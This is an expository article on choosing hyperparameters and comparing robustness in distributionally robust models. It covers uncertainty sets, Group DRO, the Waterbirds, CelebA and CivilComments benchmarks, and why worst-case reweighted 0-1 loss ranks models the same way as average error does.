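# Choosing hyperparameters and comparing robustness in distributionally robust models when the worst case is unknown

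## Distribution shift, robust training and the choices it leaves open

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a tumour detector may be trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals and then used at another, where the staining and the patients differ. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with natural shifts like this one, and models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse after the shift on all ten. They chose the datasets because performance dropped in this way, so the result shows that such losses occur in realistic settings but gives little evidence of how often. One common kind of distribution shift is subpopulation shift, in which the same groups occur in training and in use but in different proportions.

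Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Write $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training data $\hat p$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat p}\,\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single distribution by a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, the uncertainty set, and minimizes the highest expected loss over that set. If $R_q(\theta)$ stands for the model's expected loss on data from a distribution $q$, the problem is

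$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; R_q(\theta)$$

The formula describes a game in which one player chooses the model and an adversary chooses the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which that model does worst. The idea predates its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

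DRO is appealing because it offers a guarantee. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the test distribution, the model's expected loss on that distribution cannot exceed the maximum over $\mathcal{Q}$, by the definition of a maximum (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021, *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*). The guarantee does not cover test distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$, and enlarging $\mathcal{Q}$ until it must contain everything does not help. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) adds the condition that some model must be able to do well on the test distribution and on all of $\mathcal{Q}$ at once. For example, if $\mathcal{Q}$ includes both the real data and a copy with every yes-or-no label reversed, no model can be right more than half the time in the worst case, so the bound still holds but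 is too loose to be useful.

### The main uncertainty sets

Much of the literature defines $\mathcal{Q}$ as a ball, the set of all distributions within a certain distance (the radius) of the training distribution. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still gives f-divergence and Wasserstein balls as the canonical examples.

An f-divergence measures the distance of $q$ from $p$ as the training average of $f(r)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Here $r = q/p$ is the likelihood ratio, the weight that turns an average over training data into an average under $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes $f(r)=r\log r$, and the chi-squared divergence takes $f(r)=(r-1)^2$. If a group makes up 5% of the training data, a test distribution consisting only of that group gives its members a ratio of 20 and everyone else zero. Its KL distance is $\log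 20$, about 3.0, and its chi-squared distance is 19. If the group's share rises only to one half, the distances are about 0.83 and 4.3. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) puts a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared divergence, so the same set has half the radius in its notation. Both divergences are infinite when $q$ gives weight to anything that has zero weight under $p$, so the balls around a finite dataset contain only reweightings of its examples.

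Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the factor by which an adversary can multiply the weight of any example at $1/\alpha$. The adversary maximizes the loss by applying the full factor to the examples with the highest loss and giving the rest no weight, so the objective is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the cap is 20, just enough to put all the weight on any group that makes up at least 5% of the data. CVaR therefore bounds the average loss of every such group, including groups that nobody has thought of. It also bounds the average loss of every other selection of that size, such as a set of mislabelled examples that share nothing except a high loss.

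Wasserstein balls allow the examples to change. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. The distance between them is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, given the effort of moving a grain from each place to each other place. Grains can land where there was no training example, so the ball includes distributions with inputs missing from the data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes this the main argument against KL and similar balls, which leave out too many relevant distributions. For instance, the KL divergence between a continuous distribution and any finite sample drawn from it is infinite. A Wasserstein ball around the sample can contain that distribution and, according to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), can serve as a confidence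 set for the true distribution if its radius is right. The modeller must also decide how much effort each movement takes, which is hard for photographs or sentences, since a small change in pixels may or may not change what a picture shows.

Group DRO starts from knowledge about the data instead of a distance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training examples into known groups and let $\mathcal{Q}$ be every possible mixture of them. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the adversary can do no better than to put all its weight on the worst group. With $p_g$ for the distribution of group $g$, the objective reduces to the highest group loss:

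$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\; R_{p_g}(\theta)$$

The matching measure is worst-group accuracy, which some papers call robust accuracy. It is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Group DRO covers shifts as extreme as a test set from a single group, but its adversary has very little freedom because it cannot single out examples within a group. The method needs a group label for every training example.

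### Three datasets

Waterbirds is one of three datasets that provide much of the evidence on choosing robust models. Sagawa and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so a model can score well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the validation set, which is kept out of training and used to check models, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. That makes worst-group accuracy easier to measure than it would be in practice. At the training proportions, a validation set of about 1,200 images would hold some 14 waterbirds on land, and one mistake would change that group's accuracy by seven percentage points.

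CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Hair colour and gender together give four groups. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85%).

The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The version in *WILDS* has about 448,000 comments, annotated for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains that the comments mentioning each identity are split into toxic and non-toxic, and a model's score is its lowest accuracy among the resulting 16 groups. These groups overlap, since one comment can mention several identities. Results from different papers may not be directly comparable, because *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a smaller version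 with about 148,000 training comments.

### What someone must choose

Whoever trains a DRO model must choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not learn. The first is the size of the uncertainty set, which a radius or a penalty can control. Levy and colleagues treat both. In the penalized version, the adversary may move any distance from the training distribution, but the objective subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance. Under a fixed penalty strength, the adversary moves further when a model's losses are more spread out, so two models trained with the same penalty strength may have faced uncertainty sets of different sizes.

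Robust training also has the ordinary settings, which are the learning rate (the size of each training step), the strength of regularization (any device that keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely), and the number of epochs (passes through the data) before training stops. A method with a learned adversary has more hyperparameters. The one in Michel and colleagues' 2021 paper adds three, including a separate learning rate for the adversary.

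These settings can matter as much as the choice between ERM and DRO. Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on CelebA for 50 epochs with a standard L2 penalty, a form of regularization that discourages large parameters. Worst-group accuracy on the test set was 41.1%, the same as for ERM. The network had fitted every training group almost perfectly, so no group had a high training loss for the adversary to upweight. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% when they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 and lowered the learning rate to keep training stable. Stopping after one epoch with the standard penalty gave 88.3%. DRO's guarantee applies to expected losses, so a low worst-case loss on the training sample does not ensure a low one on new data from the same groups.

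The settings do not carry over between methods or tasks. On Waterbirds, a strong L2 penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% but raised Group DRO's from 76.9% to 84.6%. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, larger penalties did not help. Practitioners therefore have to compare candidate models again for each problem, and they need a criterion for doing so.

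### Why average validation accuracy can mislead

The usual criterion is average accuracy (or loss) on validation data. This makes sense under ERM because it estimates the quantity that training minimizes. DRO minimizes something else, so Michel and colleagues reject the ordinary stopping rule in their 2021 paper. In the three Group DRO runs on CelebA, average test accuracy was 94.7% for standard training, 93.5% with the strong penalty and 91.8% with early stopping, the reverse of their order by worst-group accuracy. Selecting by average accuracy would have kept the model from standard training, which misclassified most images in its worst group.

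A group adds to the average error only in proportion to its size, so a model that got every blond man in CelebA wrong would lose less than one point of average accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training against an oracle, a selection based on worst-group accuracy itself, which would be unavailable in practice. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's on average over six datasets. The gap was 18.6 points on CelebA and 30.9 on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, but only 1.9 on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures whose smallest group holds 8.6% of the training data. Group size does not fully explain these differences, since the gap was 19.9 points on a set of clinical notes with a smallest group of 4.2%.

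The rest of this discussion uses an invented case in which two models classify 10,000 validation examples, 500 of them from a minority group.

| | Examples | Errors of model A | Errors of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,500 | 450 (4.7%) | 900 (9.5%) |
| Minority | 500 | 350 (70%) | 100 (20%) |
| All | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 1,000 (10%) |

Model A has the lower average error, 8% compared with 10% for B, but B has the lower worst-group error, 20% compared with 70% for A. If the minority stays at 5% of cases and all errors matter equally, A is the better model. If the minority's share grows beyond about 8.7%, B makes fewer errors in total, and at an even split A is wrong on 37% of cases and B on 15%. A still ranks higher when an adversary can reweight the individual errors, because the worst such reweighting ranks models in the same order as average error does.

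### Three degrees of ignorance

How much a developer can learn about A and B depends on the validation data. In the best case, these include group labels, and the developer can measure the 70% and the 20% directly, subject to sampling error in small groups. Such labels are expensive, and Michel and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that collecting demographic information also raises ethical problems.

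Often the data contains the groups but does not label them. The 500 minority examples are somewhere among the 10,000, and the developer sees only the total errors, 800 against 1,000. The original CivilComments collection, for example, has about 1.5 million further training comments with toxicity labels but no identity labels, according to Koh and colleagues. Any rule for this case must either find a substitute for the missing labels or assume something about which examples belong together.

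The hardest case is a test environment that is absent from the data. Koh and colleagues call this problem domain generalization, in which the hospitals, cameras or countries in the test set do not occur in training. If the minority in the example were absent, the validation data would contain only the majority. A would then appear to make half as many errors as B, and reweighting the validation examples could not reveal the problem.

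Real problems can mix these cases. In one *WILDS* dataset, the task is to classify land use in satellite images from five world regions, with training images from before 2013. Every image has a region label, so the groups are known. On new images from the same years, an ERM model had an accuracy of 69.1% for Africa, higher than for Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy for Africa was 32.3%, the lowest of the five regions.

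## Choosing models when validation data carry group labels

If every validation example has a group label, a developer can choose models by worst-group accuracy itself. The developer trains a model for each configuration, meaning each combination of hyperparameters, and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intervals during training. Let $\hat a_g(c)$ be the validation accuracy of checkpoint $c$ on group $g$. The standard rule keeps the checkpoint whose lowest group accuracy is highest:

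$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c}\,\min_{g}\;\hat a_g(c)$$

In the invented case above, model A scores 30% and model B 80%, so the rule selects B. With 500 minority examples, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the choice is safe. Most tuning decisions are between configurations with much closer scores.

Researchers treat this rule as the reference because it estimates the quantity they later report on test data. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) follow a typical procedure. They search randomly through each method's hyperparameters, keep the configuration with the highest worst-group accuracy and train it three times with different random seeds. Yang and colleagues' oracle works the same way, but it provides only group membership, so accuracy still has to be estimated from a sample. On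 one toxicity task, discussed later, selection with group labels did worse than selection without them.

### Noise in the smallest group

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,663 of the 11,788 images in the whole dataset are of waterbirds. If their share of the validation set is the same, it has about 270 waterbirds, or 135 on each background. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a true accuracy of 70% and 135 images, that is 3.9 percentage points, so measured values from 62% to 78% would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to one point would require 2,100 waterbirds on land.

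A larger dataset may not help much. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, more than 16 times as many, but only about 170 of them would show blond men if the groups appeared in the same proportions as in the training set.

Comparisons between two checkpoints are somewhat more precise than their separate scores suggest, because both are tested on the same images and make many of the same mistakes. The difference in their scores depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 20 such images among the 135, the difference between two equally good checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one checkpoint is better.

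The lowest estimated group accuracy tends to fall below the true worst-group accuracy, because taking the minimum favors estimates that came out too low. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% on each of four groups, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of four points. The lowest estimate then averages about 66%. With 16 such groups, it averages about 63%. If one group is far worse than all the others, the minimum nearly always comes from that group and there is hardly any bias. A model that does equally well on all groups therefore tends to score below a model with one weak group, even when their true worst-group accuracies are the same. This is a problem when evaluating robust training, which often evens out the group accuracies.

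The same effect appears in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, by Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026). They study models that return a set of possible labels, and they measure coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right label. After they adjusted each of four groups to the same target, the lowest group coverage was still 1.8 to 4.5 points below the mean over the groups. Noise alone would produce a gap of about that size even if the procedure were exactly valid.

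Taking the maximum over checkpoints inflates the score. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% on the same weak group, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of four points, the best score would average about 77%. Checkpoints from a single training run have correlated errors, so the inflation is smaller, but it grows with the number of configurations a developer tries. A separate test set corrects the reported figure, but the developer may still have chosen a lucky checkpoint instead of a good one.

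### Tuning with few examples

*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) compared tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by total loss in multi-group learning, which seeks one predictor that does well on every group, where groups may overlap. The algorithm starts with a single predictor for all the data. It then repeatedly looks for a group on which another predictor would do clearly better, and adds a rule that uses that predictor for the group. One hyperparameter sets how large the improvement must be, and another controls the random noise added to the comparisons to limit overfitting.

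They simulated data on which total loss and worst-group loss conflict. Improving the predictions for one group lowers the total loss but can raise the loss of a smaller group that overlaps it. Tuning by worst-group loss lowered the worst-group loss with 26,000 training points but was unreliable with 260. With 260 points, tuning Sleeping Expert, an older randomized algorithm, by worst-group loss could result in a higher worst-group loss than tuning it by total loss.

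They conclude that a developer with plenty of validation data should tune for the target measure, but that total loss is often more reliable when data are scarce. The evidence comes from one simulated problem, and the clearest reversal involves one algorithm. However, they designed the problem so that total loss would favor the wrong models, and it could still be the better criterion with 260 points.

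Mussard and colleagues propose a compromise for data with many groups. They made image datasets by redrawing photographs in different styles, and each combination of class and style is a group. Four classes in four styles give 16 groups, and eight in eight give 64. In training, each class appears mostly in one style. Their selection score, Top-M worst-group accuracy, is the average over the $M$ groups with the lowest accuracy:

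$$\text{Top-}M(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat a_{(j)}(c),\qquad \hat a_{(1)}\le \hat a_{(2)}\le\dots$$

With $M=1$ this is the standard rule, and when $M$ equals the number of groups it is the plain mean over groups.

One experiment used a dataset of textures and a training method that discards examples until all groups are equally large. With 16 or more groups, tuning by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy on the test set than tuning by worst-group accuracy itself. With 64 groups, even overall accuracy was a slightly better criterion than worst-group accuracy. Each result is an average over 50 runs. These results are plausible because the validation groups are small. The dataset has on average 120 images for each combination of class and style, and a fifth of them are used for validation. A group's score therefore depends on at most about 24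 images, and a single image changes it by four percentage points or more.

Part of the gain may come from the search rather than the final choice. Mussard and colleagues used a program that picks each new configuration based on the scores of earlier ones. On hard datasets, worst-group accuracy was often close to zero whatever the configuration, so it gave the program little information for picking the next one.

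Averaging also changes the selection criterion. Under Top-3, a model with accuracies of 60%, 80% and 80% on its three worst groups beats one with 70% on all three, even though the first model's worst-group accuracy is ten points lower. With four groups, Top-3 excludes only the best one. The method therefore suits problems with many groups, where the noise it removes is large.

A theoretical result also points to the smallest group. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, replace the usual grid of configurations with a continuous search. An outer problem adjusts the hyperparameters to lower the worst-group validation loss, while an inner problem trains the model's last layer robustly under those hyperparameters. They bound how far the true worst-group loss of the selected model can exceed that of any fixed reference model. Leaving out constants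 and a term for the strength of regularization, the bound has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log G}{n_{\text{train}}}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log G}{n_{\text{val}}}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,\log\rho}{n_{\text{val}}}}$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, $k$ is the number of hyperparameters, and $\rho$ measures how sharply the trained model can change with the hyperparameters. The smallest groups in the training and validation sets have $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{val}}$ examples, respectively. Quadrupling the number of examples in these groups would halve the bound, but adding majority examples does not tighten it.

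The last term of the bound comes from tuning and grows with the number of hyperparameters. Group DRO has two in this analysis, but a method with a separate radius for each group has $G+2$, which makes the term about three times as large when there are 16 groups. The bound leaves its constants unspecified and assumes a convex loss, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether 135 waterbirds are enough. In practice, the continuous search selected models about as well as a grid search. On a modified CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 82.8% with learned radii and 82.1% with a grid search over the penalty and a common radius. The results varied by about three points between runs, so the main advantage of the continuous search is that it requires training fewer models.

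### Group labels in methods that claim to do without them

Many methods for training without group labels still use the labels in validation. Park and colleagues list the stages at which each method in their comparison uses labels, and several methods use none in training. But Park and colleagues select the final checkpoint of every method, including ERM, by worst-group accuracy, as do Mussard and colleagues. Using the same selection rule for all methods isolates the effect of training. However, the results then show what each method achieves with a labelled validation set, and a developer without one should not expect to match them. How much worse the developer's results are depends on the selection rule used instead.

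SCER, the method that Park and colleagues introduce, explicitly uses group labels throughout, penalizing a classifier for relying on features that differ between groups of the same class. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses group labels less obviously. It learns its representation, the features that the network computes from an image, without them. It splits the training data into two halves by how well each example fits its own class, and trains the network to do equally well on both. It then uses group labels to fit a new last layer for each saved network, on validation data in which every group has equal weight, and keeps the network and last layer with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Because the final fit uses the whole validation set, the models are ranked on the same images used to fit their last layers, so an overfitted last layer can look better than it is.

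Much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy comes from these labels. Wang and colleagues compared four variants of the first stage on Waterbirds. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the new last layer was fitted, and were all between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. In another test, they kept the representation fixed and fitted the last layer on group-balanced training data instead of validation data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 92.5% to 73.8% on Waterbirds, but only from 89.4% to 87.6% on CelebA, whose smallest training group is about 25 times as large.

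Wang and colleagues sort published results by the labels each method used. The table below summarizes their list and gives worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

| Use of group labels | Methods | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 59.1% | 83.1% |
| Selection only | 4 | 76.3% | 82.1% |
| Fitting on validation data and selection | 6 | 80.9% | 87.0% |
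| Training and selection | 2 | 81.3% | 83.4% |

ProME's 87.0% should be compared with the results of the five other methods that also fit on group-labelled validation data, the best of which reached 83.9%. Comparisons across the table's rows are less informative. The best method without any group labels did better than all four that used them for selection, and the results come from different experimental protocols.

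Differences in protocol can affect worst-group accuracy more than the choice of method does. For Group DRO on Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% and Park and colleagues list 78.6%, though both figures come from selection with group labels. SCER's 91.2% is well above the lower figure but about the same as the higher one. Comparing the robustness of two methods therefore requires the same label access, hyperparameter search and training set-up for both.

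Labelling fewer validation images saves money, but the labelled set still needs enough examples from the smallest group, whose size again determines how noisy the selection is. In their experiments without training labels, Shen and colleagues use group labels for 15% of CelebA's validation images. At the training proportions, that sample would contain about 25 blond men. They use one part of the sample for a model that predicts group membership and the other for tuning.

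### Shifts inside a group

Worst-group accuracy covers only labeled groups, and only as the validation data represent them. Group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) argues that this assumption is weakest for minority groups, because a few examples may not represent a group well.

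One extension of Group DRO enlarges the uncertainty set so that the adversary can shift each group's distribution as well as choose the mixture of groups. Each group can move by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is its number of training examples, so smaller groups can move further. The distance is measured in the network's representation instead of in pixels. On Waterbirds, the smallest group could move about eight times as far as the largest.

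Shen and colleagues tested such a shift with a modified CelebA in which the blond men in the training and validation sets wear no glasses and those in the test set all do. Group DRO's average accuracy was 92.7%, but its worst-group accuracy was 59.2%. Wang and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% for the same method on the ordinary version of CelebA. The protocols differ, so the 30-point gap is only a rough measure of the shift's effect. More validation images of the same kind would not have helped, because they would only have made the estimate for blond men without glasses more precise.

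The method of Jo and colleagues reached 72.4% on this test, and the bilevel method of Shen and colleagues reached 82.8%. The bilevel method also fits the network's representation to the labelled validation data, so its result cannot be credited to better selection alone. With all radii set to zero, and so no explicit protection against shifts inside a group, it still reached 77.0%. Most of its advantage over Group DRO must therefore come from something other than the radii.

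The results were closer when the validation data contained the shift. In a test with coloured digits, Shen and colleagues rotated the minority group's digits by 90 degrees in both the validation and test sets. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 74.2% for their own method. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the smaller gap is what one would expect if selection can respond only to shifts that the validation data include.

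The minimum also doesn't show which group is worst. Two models can both score 70%, one because it fails on waterbirds on land and the other because it fails on landbirds on water. The standard rule treats them as equal, but they would perform differently wherever one of these groups is more common. Octadion and colleagues face this problem when comparing how differently models score the worst group and the rest. The comparison can rank models only if the same group is worst in each, so they identify the worst group separately in each evaluation. The worst group need not be a minority. In their Waterbirds tests, the group with the lowest coverage made up 2.5% of the data used to set the threshold for the label sets, but in their resampled version of CelebA it made up 47.5%.

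Worst-group accuracy also doesn't determine how reliable a model is in other respects, such as coverage, which is how often its label sets contain the right answer. In one Waterbirds experiment, an ordinary model's coverage was 89% across all test images, close to the target of 90%, but only 51% for waterbirds on land. Giving each group its own threshold closed most of that gap without retraining. Choosing the training method with the highest worst-group accuracy did little harm to coverage. In seven of eight settings, that method's coverage shortfall was not significantly larger than the smallest shortfall among the methods. But the threshold rule affected the worst group's coverage far more than the training method did.

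## Why the worst reweighting of the data ranks models like average error

Without group labels, a developer cannot compute worst-group accuracy, but can use the validation data to compute the worst-case loss that DRO minimizes in training, and keep the model with the lowest value. For CVaR or an f-divergence ball, this requires only the model's loss on each validation example. But if that loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this rule selects the same model as average accuracy does, apart from ties.

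Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the worst reweighting within an f-divergence ball ranks models like average error. Their theorem is for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

### The derivation

Let $e$ be a model's error rate on the validation data. The adversary gives each example a likelihood ratio $r$. These ratios must average 1, and the average of $f(r)$ may not exceed the radius $\rho$. Correct predictions have zero 0-1 loss, so the expected loss after reweighting is the share $w$ of the total weight that falls on errors. The adversary can raise this loss only by moving weight from correct predictions to errors.

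Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give a short proof that it may as well treat all errors alike. Take any permitted reweighting. Replace the ratios of the errors by their average, and do the same for the correct predictions. The share $w$ stays the same. Because $f$ is convex, averaging cannot increase the distance from the original data, so the new reweighting is still in the ball. Every error now has the ratio $w/e$ and every correct prediction has $(1-w)/(1-e)$. The worst-case error is therefore the largest $w$ that the radius allows:

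$$W_\rho(e)=\max\Big\{w\in[e,1]:\; e\,f\!\Big(\frac{w}{e}\Big)+(1-e)\,f\!\Big(\frac{1-w}{1-e}\Big)\le\rho\Big\}$$

This formula depends on the model only through its error rate $e$, so two models with the same error rate have the same worst-case error, even if one spreads its errors evenly across groups and the other makes them all in one group.

We still have to show that $W_\rho$ rises with the error rate. Suppose a second model has a higher error rate $e'$. If $e'$ is at least $W_\rho(e)$, the second model is at least as bad before reweighting as the first is after it. Otherwise the adversary can raise the weight on the second model's errors from $e'$ to $W_\rho(e)$. This is a shorter move than the one from $e$, so it leaves part of the radius unused, and the adversary can raise the weight further. The worst-case error therefore rises with the error rate until it reaches 1, where all the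 weight is on errors, and stays at 1 for every higher error rate.

The result holds for a finite validation set as well as for the distribution it was drawn from. It also holds for every f-divergence and every radius, so changing either one changes the scores but never reverses the order of two models. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer who tunes regularization strength by worst-case 0-1 loss will therefore choose the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

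### Scores for the two models

CVaR and the chi-squared ball have simple closed forms. For CVaR, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, derive

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{1,\;e/\alpha\}$$

The cap of $1/\alpha$ on each weight gives the second term, and the adversary runs out of correct predictions to take weight from once $e$ reaches $\alpha$. For the chi-squared divergence with a factor of one half in front, Aigner-Horev and colleagues give

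$$W_\rho(e)=e+\sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)}\qquad\text{for } e<\frac{1}{1+2\rho}$$

and $W_\rho(e)=1$ for higher error rates. In the invented case of 10,000 validation examples, model A has an error rate of 8% and model B of 10%, and they score as follows.

| Uncertainty set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=1$ | 0.46 | 0.52 |
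| Chi-squared, $\rho=9.5$ | 1 | 1 |

With the smaller uncertainty sets, the rule picks A, which is wrong on 70% of the minority. The larger sets are just large enough to contain a test distribution made up only of the minority, which is 5% of the data. With these, the rule cannot separate the models, because the adversary can put all the weight on any 5% of the examples and both models are wrong on at least 5%.

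The same difficulty arises with any small group. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so setting the CVaR level $\alpha$ to 0.85% to cover them gives a score of 1 to every model with an error rate of 0.85% or more. Typical models for that task are wrong on about 5% of images, so they all score 1. When a model's error rate $e$ is below $\alpha$, its CVaR score $e/\alpha$ is the error rate that a group with share $\alpha$ would have if every error fell inside it.

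A worst-case score is also harder to estimate than the error rate it depends on. With a chi-squared radius of 1, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% raises the worst-case error from 15.1% to 21.8%, while a rise from 10% to 11% raises it by only about three points. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that this amplification is strongest near zero error, so estimating the worst-case error of an accurate model takes much more data. They show that ordinary error minimization needs no more data for this purpose than the best possible method, up to logarithmic factors.

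Other summaries of the loss do not help either. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to quantiles and to tilted risk, which averages exponentials of the loss so that high losses count for more. The 0-1 loss takes only two values, so the error rate determines its whole distribution. For example, the 95th percentile of the loss is 0 if a model is wrong on at most 5% of the data and 1 otherwise.

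### Continuous losses

The theorem does not cover continuous losses such as the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. Ranking models by the CVaR of these losses can produce a different order from ranking them by average error, but the new order is not necessarily closer to the ranking by worst-group accuracy.

Suppose each of A's 800 errors has a log loss of 2 and each of B's 1,000 errors has a log loss of 1. CVaR with $\alpha=0.05$ averages the 500 highest losses, so A scores 2, B scores 1, and the rule selects B. If the two losses are swapped, the rule selects A, even though the errors in the minority are the same and only the models' confidence in their mistakes has changed.

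*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows how a tail criterion affects confidence. In its example, one of two labels is right with probability 0.8, and a forecaster minimizes the average amount by which the log loss exceeds 0.5, as CVaR does for a fixed threshold. The best forecast for the likelier label is then about 0.61, compared with 0.8 when minimizing average log loss. The loss when the other label is right falls from 1.61 to 0.93, but the predicted label stays the same.

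Hu and colleagues compared ERM with DRO over a KL ball, using linear models trained with log loss on eight datasets. DRO had the lower worst-case log loss, as expected, but its test error was higher than ERM's in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.5 percentage points. By their theorem, its worst-case 0-1 loss was therefore at least as high as ERM's. Choosing the model with the lower worst-case log loss would have meant choosing the one with more errors.

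### A selection study on CelebA

The most direct evidence on selection comes from an appendix to Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), *DORO*. They trained models on CelebA with five methods, saved a checkpoint after each of 30 epochs and compared four rules for choosing among them. One rule, the oracle, used worst-group validation accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, which combine hair colour with eight attributes such as male, young or wavy-haired. The other three used no group labels and chose the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy, the lowest CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ or the lowest CVaR-DORO loss. CVaR-DORO discards the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses as possible outliers and takes the CVaR of the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

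| Training method | Oracle | Average accuracy | CVaR | CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Chi-squared DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

Among the models trained with CVaR-DORO, the group-blind rules lost between 27 and 32 points compared with the oracle, enough to cancel the benefit of robust training. CVaR-DORO was 18 points better than ERM with oracle selection, but the two were about equal with selection by average accuracy. The CVaR-DORO checkpoints selected by the three group-blind rules all had an average accuracy of about 95.6%, compared with 92.9% for the oracle's choices. In practice, selecting by a continuous worst-case loss led to much the same kind of model as selecting by average accuracy, though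 this does not follow from the theorem.

The order of the group-blind rules is less certain. Average accuracy came first for models trained with ERM, CVaR and CVaR-DORO, and last for both kinds of chi-squared training. However, the 95% confidence intervals for selection by CVaR in the chi-squared rows extend 11 or 12 points to either side, which is too wide to establish that CVaR is the better rule there. The differences of about one point for ERM and CVaR training are also within the noise. The clearest difference is for CVaR-DORO training, where average accuracy led by 45.4% to 39.8%.

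### Why a bound can give the wrong order

Zhai and colleagues attribute CVaR's failure to its being only an upper bound on worst-group loss. With a suitable $\alpha$, a low CVaR guarantees a low worst-group loss. But the gap between the two varies from model to model, so the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss.

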